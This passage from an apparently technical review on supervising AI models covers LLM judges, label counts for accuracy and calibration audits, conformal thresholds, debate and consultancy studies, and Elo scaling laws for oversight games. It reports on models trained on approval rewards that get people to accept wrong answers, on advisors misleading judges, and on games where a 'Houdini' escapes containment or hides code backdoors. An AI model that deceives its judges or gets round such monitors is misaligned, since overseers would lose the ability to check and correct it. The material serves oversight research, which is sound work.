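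A judge that often agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of answers that must be checked. If a model is 90 per cent accurate, a judge that accepts a random 90 per cent of its answers agrees with the truth 82 per cent of the time. The judge's acceptance rate also matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

A judge's uncorrected verdicts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80 per cent accuracy and marks models against its own answers. Two models answer correctly every question the judge does, and some that it doesn't, for overall accuracies of 85 and 95 per cent. Because the judge marks them wrong wherever they correct its mistakes, it gives the 85 per cent model a score of 95 and the 95 per cent model a score of 85. Labels would fix the ranking, but Dorner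 and colleagues show that in such a case the judge's verdicts raise the value of each label by at most an eighth.

The measured savings were mostly well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues had leading models from mid-2024 grade one another on MMLU, using the judge's own answers as the answer key, and calculated the best possible saving from the correlation. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when flagship models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged open-ended conversations on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects helped little, and the factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged stronger models.

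Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped more. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged a model about five points less accurate than itself, but not when it judged a stronger one. These models are old now, but the limit is mathematical and depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

A supervisor can manage with slightly fewer labels by accepting some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labelled answers to set plausible ranges for the judge's two acceptance rates, then find the error rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. When labels are few, this stops the estimate from relying on an implausibly good or bad judge. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, and a version that groups answers by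 the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent. A 30 per cent reduction is equivalent to having roughly 40 per cent more labels.

### Why calibration takes more labels than accuracy

Accuracy is a single number, but a claim that confidence scores are calibrated means that confidence matches accuracy at every level of confidence. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across those levels.

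To estimate it, an auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence and measures the gap in each bin. Wide bins hide gaps that vary within them, while narrow bins contain few answers and give noisy measurements. Wang assumes that the gap changes by at most $L$ times any change in confidence. With $B$ bins, wide bins cause an error of up to about $L/B$ and noise adds about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. Making the two equal gives a total error of about

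$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Halving the error in a binned calibration estimate takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for accuracy. A bin with no true gap between confidence and accuracy will still show one by chance. Because the estimate adds up the absolute sizes of the gaps, these chance gaps always increase the total instead of cancelling out.

Wang argues that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The strongest support is a 1999 theorem by Lepski, Nemirovski and Spokoiny, which Wang carries over to calibration. A supplementary proof in the preprint fails because every case it considers has the same calibration error, so an auditor who knows the possible cases has nothing to estimate. The rate assumes that scores are spread over a continuous range. If a judge reports one of ten confidence levels, there are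 only ten accuracies to measure, and the ordinary square-root rule applies to each.

For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, Wang uses $L = 1.4$, $\varepsilon = 0.16$ and $m = 14{,}042$. The formula gives 0.025, which matches a table in the preprint, but Wang reports 0.028 in the main text and concludes that calibration is 4.7 times harder to verify than accuracy. With the correct figure, the ratio is about four. This is only a rough comparison, because the accuracy figure is two standard errors and the calibration formula omits an unknown constant.

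Using the calibration threshold to judge differences in accuracy is a more serious mistake. Wang does this in concluding that 77 per cent of the comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects are noise. In one comparison, two models scored 89 and 78 per cent on 390 macroeconomics questions. The 11-point gap is below the calibration threshold of 13.7 points, but it is very unlikely to be chance, because two standard errors of the difference are only about five points.

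### Whether better models are harder to audit

Wang's main claim, that better models are harder to audit, depends on the precision the auditor wants. The table uses the formula with $L = 1$ and ignores the unknown constant, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Model's error rate | Labels to estimate calibration error within 2 points | Labels to estimate it within half the error rate |
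|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20,000 | 310 |
| 5% | 6,250 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 80,000 |

At a fixed margin of error, a better model needs fewer labels. It needs more only if the margin has to shrink in proportion to the error rate. Requiring that is a choice about what to measure, but it is often reasonable, because a model that reports 99 per cent confidence and is right 98 per cent of the time makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies.

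Wang's threshold near $m\varepsilon = 1$, below which miscalibration is supposed to be undetectable, depends on the same choice. If a model's stated confidence is 99 per cent, 50 checks will find no errors about 61 per cent of the time if that figure is accurate and 36 per cent of the time if the true accuracy is 98 per cent, so a sample without errors barely distinguishes the two. To detect a gap as large as the error rate, the auditor needs enough checks to expect at least one error.

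Larger gaps between reported confidence and actual accuracy are easier to detect. Suppose a model reports 70 per cent confidence but is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Ten checks will almost certainly all come out right, which would happen only 3 per cent of the time if the model's accuracy were 70 per cent. The miscalibration is easy to detect here even though $m\varepsilon$ is 0.01, far below the threshold.

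Showing that a model is miscalibrated is often much easier than measuring its calibration error exactly. The calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and that difference has the ordinary error bar. Wang's three models were overconfident at almost every confidence level, so the two figures were nearly equal for each model. Llama 3.1 405B had an average confidence of 96 per cent and an accuracy of 84 per cent, a difference of 12 points, and its calibration error was 11.8 points. Checking a hundred randomly chosen answers would measure the difference to within about four points, which is enough to detect a gap of 12. The cube-root rule matters when the auditor wants to certify that the calibration error is small. A small average difference can't establish that, because positive and negative gaps can cancel.

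Wang also calculates that a regulator checking ten demographic groups would need 1.25 million labelled medical images, when only about 700,000 are available. The calculation assumes a separate random sample for each group. But if each group makes up 5 per cent of patients, one sample of 125,000 contains about 6,250 images from every group, which is the number the formula requires. Multi-calibration involves similar requirements for many overlapping groups, and one sample can be used to check them all.

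### Choosing which cases to test

An auditor with many unlabelled answers can choose which confidence levels to check. In Wang's scheme, the auditor uses half its checks to find out whether the model is over- or underconfident at each level, and the other half to measure the gap where its direction is clear. Once the auditor knows the direction, chance errors at different levels can cancel. Wang concludes that the error falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, whatever $L$ is. With the MMLU figures above, the error is 0.003 instead of 0.025.

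The proof assumes, without justification, that the calibration gap can't stay close to zero for long, so its direction is unclear only over a narrow range of confidence. But $L$ only limits how fast the gap can change, so the gap may stay near zero everywhere and switch direction many times. In the experiments, choosing which cases to label brought the error below one point with 2,000 labels for all three models. However, these models were overconfident almost everywhere, which is the easiest situation for the method. The gain may well be real for such models, but Wang has not shown it for every model.

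The claim about multi-step systems has a similar weakness. If a system has $K$ steps and each can magnify a change in its input by a factor of $L$, the whole system can magnify a change by about $L^K$. Wang concludes that the number of labels needed to verify calibration grows at least as fast, so that ten steps with $L = 2$ would need 1,024 times as many labels as one step. The preprint's formula gives a factor of 512, since a single step already has $L = 2$. More importantly, $L^K$ is the most the system could magnify a change. A real system may magnify it much less, so this limit doesn't prove that the number of labels must grow that fast.

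Wang's only real pipeline had two steps, and its estimated $L$ was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single model. The plausible range for the single model's $L$ reached 3.02, so this is weak evidence of a difference. In any case, the ordinary binomial rule applies to the accuracy of a system's final answers, however many steps produced them.

### What verdicts can't reveal without labels

Wang claims that any method without ground-truth labels can misestimate calibration error by at least 0.5, no matter how many answers it examines or how capable the judge is. The proof compares two worlds in which the model gives the same answers with the same confidence. In one, the model is perfectly calibrated, and in the other, its accuracy exceeds its confidence by 1 everywhere. An auditor without labels sees the same data in both worlds and gives the same estimate, so in at least one of them the estimate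 must be off by at least half the difference between the two calibration errors.

But a model with 90 per cent confidence would need an accuracy of 190 per cent to have a gap of 1. If every answer has confidence $p$, the accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap is $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The corrected bound is

$$\frac{\max(p,\,1-p)}{2},$$

which is 0.45 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.25 at 50 per cent. The argument survives with a smaller number, but its worst case is a model that is 90 per cent confident and always wrong. If the supervisor already knows that the accuracy is between 80 and 100 per cent, the calibration error at 90 per cent confidence is at most 0.1, and a guess of 0.05 can't be off by more than 0.05.

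The proof also assumes that the judge's output would be the same in both worlds. This is reasonable for a method that only measures how often the model repeats the same answer, but wrong for a judge with independent knowledge. For example, a calculator can show that a multiplication is wrong without a label, and a historian may recognise a wrong date.

Such a judge is very useful if the supervisor knows its error rates. For a model that is 90 per cent accurate, applying the correction described in the first section to 950 of that judge's verdicts gives an estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points, as precise as 230 fresh labels. Doing the same at each confidence level would reveal miscalibration. But this works only if the judge's measured error rates still hold for this model.

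Wang's experiments add little support for the claim. A model's confidence usually had no statistically significant correlation with the size of its calibration gap. Several of these correlations have values consistent only with three bins of data, and with three points even a strong relationship would rarely be significant.

In a related theorem, Wang claims that access to a model's weights, architecture and training data doesn't help to estimate calibration error, unless it shows that the gap follows a simple formula with a few unknown numbers. But Wang proves only that the error stays above a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which is much lower than the cube-root rate for an auditor without access. To reach a precision of two points on the MMLU figures, the cube-root formula requires 28,000 labels and the square-root formula requires 400, so the proof does not rule out that access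 could cut the labels needed by a factor of 70.

The theorem also assumes that an auditor with access to the model can learn nothing more about which answers are right than the confidence scores already show. This assumption would fail if the model's activations distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than its confidence does. It fails completely for a short sorting program, because an auditor can read the code and prove that every output will be correct.

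### When the supervisor can identify a judge's bias

The part of Wang's argument that still holds is that a supervisor can't tell how good a judge is from its verdicts alone. Shen and colleagues show that, however many verdicts the supervisor collects, they determine only the overall acceptance rate, $f + (a-f)\theta$, where $a$ and $f$ are the judge's acceptance rates on right and wrong answers and $\theta$ is the share of answers that are right. An acceptance rate of 84 per cent could come from the judge above assessing a model that is 90 per cent accurate, or from a perfect judge assessing a model that is 84 per cent accurate.

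Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, find the same problem when a judge compares answers in pairs. Many judges prefer longer or more elaborate answers. A common remedy is to assume that the judge favours answer A over answer B with log-odds

$$q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + k,$$

where $q$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration and $k$ its preference for whichever answer comes first. The analyst then estimates $c$ and subtracts its effect.

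But the comparisons can't determine $c$. Lowering $c$ by one and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by one leaves the predicted odds of every comparison unchanged. The comparisons therefore look the same whether the judge unfairly favours elaborate answers or those answers are actually better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every value of $c$ fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The bias towards the first answer is easy to identify, because the analyst can show the same pair in both orders.

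When software reports a corrected score anyway, the correction comes from its starting assumptions, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the correction helped when the two were roughly unrelated and did harm once their correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to get the missing information. The first is for the supervisor to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so a preference for the elaborate one must be bias. The second is to label a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with the labels. With ten or more labels, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But many of those trials reused the same data, and Xu and colleagues claim only that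 the rate of such approvals is below about 6 per cent, the same bound that 50 independent checks with no harmful approvals would give.

### An acceptance threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration avoids some of these difficulties. It uses any score, even a badly calibrated one, to set an acceptance threshold that limits the false acceptance rate.

Suppose the judge scores each answer, and the supervisor has found 19 wrong answers by full checking. The supervisor then accepts only answers that score higher than all 19. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as those 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the supervisor accepts the new one with probability at most 1/20.

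To keep the false acceptance rate at or below $\alpha$ with $k$ labelled wrong answers, the supervisor sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position $(1-\alpha)(k+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. This guarantee holds regardless of how the judge produces its scores or how they relate to probabilities. It holds even if the scores are useless, but the threshold will then reject nearly all the right answers too.

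Only the checked answers that turn out to be wrong matter here, and a good model produces few of them. Finding 19 wrong answers takes about 190 random checks if the error rate is 10 per cent, and 1,900 if it is 1 per cent. The supervisor who found five errors in 50 checks can guarantee only that the false acceptance rate is at most one in six.

The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the supervisor might have drawn. If a particular set of 19 wrong answers happens to have low scores, the threshold will be too lenient. The actual false acceptance rate exceeds 10 per cent for about one in seven sets of 19. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 5 per cent, the supervisor needs a threshold above the scores of 59 wrong answers, which is the $3/m$ rule again.

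A variant limits the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which may be closer to what the supervisor cares about. After labelling 50 randomly chosen answers, the supervisor can set the lowest threshold that accepts none of the wrong ones. On average, at most one in 51 new answers will then be both wrong and accepted. That is about 19 of the remaining 950, compared with 95 if the supervisor accepted them all. If the threshold accepts 60 per cent of the answers, up to about 3 per cent of the accepted ones will be wrong.

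All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. If a tenth of next year's wrong answers are of a new kind that always scores high enough to be accepted, a threshold with a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent on the labelled cases will accept 14.5 per cent of all wrong answers that year. Training a model to maximise the judge's scores can produce such answers.

A change is easier to handle if only the mix of topics shifts and scores within each topic behave as before. The supervisor can then give more weight to labels from topics that have become more common. It could also set a separate threshold for each topic, but it would then need 19 wrong answers per topic for a 5 per cent guarantee.

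If the model or its users keep changing, the supervisor has to keep collecting labels. Wang calculates how long a calibration audit lasts by dividing its precision by the rate at which the calibration error drifts. For example, an audit accurate to two points lasts two months if the error can drift by one point a month. Wang assumes this drift rate, and a supervisor would need fresh labels to measure it.

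## How accurate weaker judges are in experiments

The calculations so far have taken the judge's error rates as given. To measure them for a judge who knows less than the model, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge can't work out alone. One way is to ask the judge and the model the same question about a story that only the model can read. Experimenters can also have a weaker language model judge a stronger one. Or they can ask non-experts questions from a field such as surgery, let them consult a model, and mark their answers against an expert's. Researchers call this last design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's.

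A judge who lacks only the text could follow every argument about it if given a copy, but a weaker model may fail to follow an argument even when it has all the evidence. The weaker model's position is closer to that of a reader facing a 1,147-page proof.

### One advisor or two debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a question about a science-fiction story with one right and one wrong answer, but withheld the story itself. The stories were each roughly 28,000 characters long, and the questions were ones that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. An unaided judge could do little more than guess. In 91 per cent of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability of between 45 and 55 per cent.

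In a debate, two people who had read the story defended opposite answers. In the comparison condition, which the researchers call consultancy, the judge questioned a single advisor, whom they told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and advisors could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

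where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of extra rounds. A judge who reached 80 per cent after two extra rounds scored about −0.42. The penalty matters because unlimited rounds would let the debaters reveal the whole story.

Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debaters were skilled, as the 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 took their place, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. They think debate works better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy works worse as consultants do. Their analysis of the judges' errors is consistent with this. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument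 or piece of evidence. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence.

A supervisor can't compare these percentages directly with a model's accuracy. Always believing an advisor who is wrong half the time gives 50 per cent accuracy, but if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a supervisor who always believes it will be right more often than the debate judges were. Debate could still be useful as a filter. If the judges accept 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 5.25, so about 98 per cent of the answers they accept from the 90 per cent accurate model would be right.

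Two studies in 2024 used language models as the advisors and debaters. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the advisor. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisors, which made them less accurate when the advisor had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges too, on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be accuracy clearly above that of the unaided judge and close to that of a judge with the text, and they found neither.

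Kenton and colleagues also let the advisor choose which answer to defend. This is more realistic, since a person using a model usually hears a case only for the answer the model chose. Zhang and colleagues point out that deciding whether to rely on a deployed model has the same structure as consultancy. When the advisor could choose the answer, judges were not consistently more accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. They did better with debate when the model chose the wrong answer and worse when it chose the right one.

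Debate also helped human judges more than an assigned advisor did on a more contentious subject, factual claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged these claims before and after hearing from models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single advisor. Among people with mainstream prior beliefs, the advisor lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. Unlike the readers of unfamiliar stories, these judges already knew something about the subject, but an advisor could still persuade them to abandon what they knew.

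### Scoring judges in Elo points

From a single accuracy figure, a supervisor can't tell what will happen as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out by treating supervision as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. They had language models play both roles against one another and rated them in Elo points, as chess federations rate players. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

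$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Each model also has a general rating $g$ from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues proposed that a model's rating in a game follows a line that is flat, then rising, then flat again:

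$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play, and one above $g_2$ plays as well as anyone can. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points in the game.

The first test of the curve used a counting game. Two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three phases of the curve, with some scatter among the weaker models. The top of the curve was flat because the better models had found the winning strategy and could not improve on it.

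The curves differed greatly across four supervision games. A statistical test determined whether to use the full curve or a simpler version of it. The last column gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

| Game | Guard's task | How ratings change with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Both rise, the Guard's more steeply | 13.5% |
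| Debate | Choose the right answer after a debate | The judge's rises, the debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both rise, the Houdini's more steeply but from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | The Guard's rises, the Houdini's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge guessing at random would get 50 per cent, whereas a player making random choices in the other games would almost never win.

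These success rates come from extending the fitted lines, not from observation. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team's summary of the work, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 points is wider than the full range. The estimates also assume that no rating levels off at higher abilities, although the proposed curve includes levelling off.

The estimates allow supervision in stages as well, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. If a game point is worth one general point in both roles, and $D$ is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, then splitting a general gap of $\Delta$ into $n$ stages gives

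$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(\Delta/n - D)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

With $\Delta = 400$ and $D = 400$, a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four stages, the total falls to 52 per cent. If the supervisor has no advantage ($D = 0$), one stage succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two stages only 6 per cent, so adding stages helps only if the game favours the supervisor. These totals assume that the stages are independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an error in one stage could affect the next.

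Their most encouraging result is that judges were no less accurate when the debaters were better, and better judges were more accurate. This is compatible with the finding that stronger advisors mislead judges more, because in a debate the honest side gets stronger too. On one of the four question sets, however, accuracy changed little with either debater or judge skill. Recchia and colleagues offer another explanation for the better judges' higher accuracy, which is that they may simply have known more of the answers, since the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. Separating the two explanations would require measuring each judge's accuracy on the same questions without a debate.

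### Whether the judge has to be stronger

The Elo curves describe a judge by its general ability, and leave out how closely its knowledge overlaps with the model's. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how much of each matters. One small model answered a question and a second model processed the answer. The researchers did not use a verdict from the second model. They calculated how improbable the answer was according to its predictions:

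$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the second model gave to the answer's $t$-th token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10. A high value is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

The warning's score is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher perplexity than a random right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the MMLU exam, the score averaged 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with about 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model was especially useful when the first was confident and wrong. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked much worse, with a score of 0.52.

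On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the difference in accuracy between the two models did not predict how well the method found errors ($\rho = 0.12$, $p = 0.71$). Some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size but from different families. On TriviaQA, a set of open general-knowledge questions, a larger difference was associated with better detection ($\rho = 0.63$, $p = 0.03$). Gorbett and Jana suggest that a second model of about the same ability, trained differently, is enough for multiple-choice questions, but that for open questions it needs factual knowledge that the first lacks.

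That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The reported $p$-values imply about a dozen pairs for each correlation. With so few, the MMLU data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65, which includes the TriviaQA value. The pairs also aren't independent, since the same seven models appear in several of them.

The experiment also didn't test a checker weaker than the model it checks, which is the case that matters most to a limited supervisor. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The results suggest that a checker no more accurate than the model can sometimes work, but they give no evidence that a less accurate one can. In one pair on TriviaQA whose accuracies differed by a single point, the score fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, although the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The researchers attribute this to gaps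 in knowledge that the two models shared.

### Why shared errors make a judge less useful

A judge who makes the same mistakes as the model will accept exactly the answers that most need rejecting. The effect is easiest to see with two-option questions and a judge who answers each question alone, then accepts the model's answer if the two agree. When both are wrong, they agree, and the judge accepts a wrong answer. If each has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and the correlation between their errors is $\varphi$, the probability of this is

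$$\varepsilon^2 + \varphi\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured such correlations on tasks related to AI safety. The correlation was 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between a model and the majority answer of three people. The table applies both figures to 1,000 answers from a model, assuming the model and the judge are each right 90 per cent of the time.

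| Correlation between errors | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 0.41 (model and people) | 847 | 47 | 94.7% |
| 0.60 (two models) | 864 | 64 | 93.1% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

The judge's accuracy is the same in every row, but its false acceptance rate rises from 10 to 100 per cent. The two measured correlations come from tasks on which both people and models failed about a third of the time, so they might be different for a more accurate model. The correlations are still a reason to test a judge on the model's mistakes instead of relying on the judge's overall accuracy.

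### People who see the model's answer

People and models make somewhat different mistakes, so even a person who is less accurate than the model could be a useful judge. But people usually see the model's answer before giving their own verdict, which can make their mistakes more like the model's.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of more than 420 people on 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long texts and spotting deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 per cent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

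The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, but only for questions on which the model had low confidence. On the 122 such questions in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

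People evidently gained more from the model's good suggestions than from any improvement in spotting the bad ones. But the model was right on about 46 of these questions and wrong on about 76, judging from its accuracy, and these samples are too small to rule out a moderate gain where it was wrong. The study also selected low-confidence questions, so it left out the confident errors that a supervisor would most like a judge to catch.

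Shi and colleagues followed this up with 3,957 items from eight datasets, including transcripts in which a model might be lying and plans in which it might do something unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the majority answer of three people on each item. Without help, these three-person committees were about as accurate as Sonnet (62.5 per cent against 65.3). On 12.7 per cent of the items, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

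One form of help showed people the model's top three answers in random order, without showing which one it ranked first. In the other, the model split the task into smaller questions and left those where its confidence was low for the person to answer. In practice it left very few, and on a set of questions about different cultures it answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself.

| | Without help | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
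|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When the model was right, they agreed with it more often, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. On detailed plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with Sonnet's help and 84.9 with Gemini's.

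Seeing the right answer among the alternatives didn't help people much. When the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was correct, people choosing from the list picked it only 11 per cent of the time in a dataset about lying and 16 per cent in one about people's emotions and values.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. Their results are also worse than those of Xu and colleagues, who found no loss of accuracy where the model was wrong. The choice of questions may explain part of this. In Xu and colleagues' study, people with no help got only 28 per cent of the low-confidence questions right, so there were fewer correct answers to lose when the model was wrong.

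Shi and colleagues also tried combining the human and model answers afterwards, testing 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best selection rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the human or model answers alone, whichever were more accurate. People had corrected some of the model's errors, but neither their confidence nor the model's reliably identified those corrections.

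### Conversation and research as remedies

Judges who can question a model may still rely on it blindly. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on the MMLU questions, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. People may have done well on these questions simply by answering the ones they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps less as models come to know everything their users know.

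They therefore ran two experiments on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In each, the model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 per cent, significantly below the 75 per cent they would have got by accepting all of the model's answers. On average, people multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so the conversations gave them some useful evidence but also made them more confident in wrong answers.

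Half the participants first read arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. The exploratory result resembles Kenton and colleagues' finding that hearing the other side helped language-model judges mainly when the model being judged was wrong.

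The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to test its answer. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the listed questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have helped.

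People in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers call this confirmation bias, because people may have taken evidence for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. Partway through, the researchers introduced a bonus for correct answers, but it did not remove the effect.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result is a reason to test whether judges should commit to their own answer before they see the model's.

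Some real models would be harder for people to judge than the ones in these experiments. In the 2024 study described in the first section, Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reward that imitated human approval, and people then accepted more of its wrong answers. None of the later human studies above trained a model to win its own judges' approval. Recchia and colleagues mention such training as a way to make the single advisor a tougher opponent. Even without that training, they knew of no published test with a modern model in which human judges did better under another protocol than when they heard the model argue for its preferred answer.

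The sessions were also short compared with the time a person would spend supervising AI as a job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that prolonged use of AI systems erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires.

### Only questions with known answers

All these experiments depend on an answer key, which restricts the questions they can use. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 benchmarks and kept eight datasets. They required labels that were at least 90 per cent accurate and a model accuracy below 70 per cent at screening. Xu and colleagues left one set of questions out of their main comparison because the model got 98.3 per cent right, with only three errors in 180 test questions. The tests therefore contain many questions that models still fail, and they are least able to measure how judges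 perform on the rare errors of a very good model.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model is wrong on 1 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the key is independently wrong on 5 per cent, the two will disagree on about 6 per cent. In about five in six of those disagreements, the model will be right and the key wrong. A judge who accepts these correct answers will seem to have a high false acceptance rate.

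Experimenters also decide how the model goes wrong. In consultancy, they instruct an advisor to defend a false answer, and Engels and colleagues likewise used prompts to make models act as opponents. Errors made on instruction may be easier or harder for a judge to notice than errors a model makes unprompted or has learned to hide during training.

A supervisor who uses these error rates has to assume that they also hold for questions without an answer key. For forecasts, the supervisor can test that assumption once the outcomes are known. For a long proof, the supervisor can give mathematicians other proofs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws they catch, but the new proof may contain a kind of flaw that nobody has found yet.

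## Debate: using two models to shorten the check

The human judges in the experiments above did better with debates than with a single advisor, but language-model judges often gained little. Theorists study what a judge could establish if both debaters argued as well as possible, and how little of the argument the judge would have to check.

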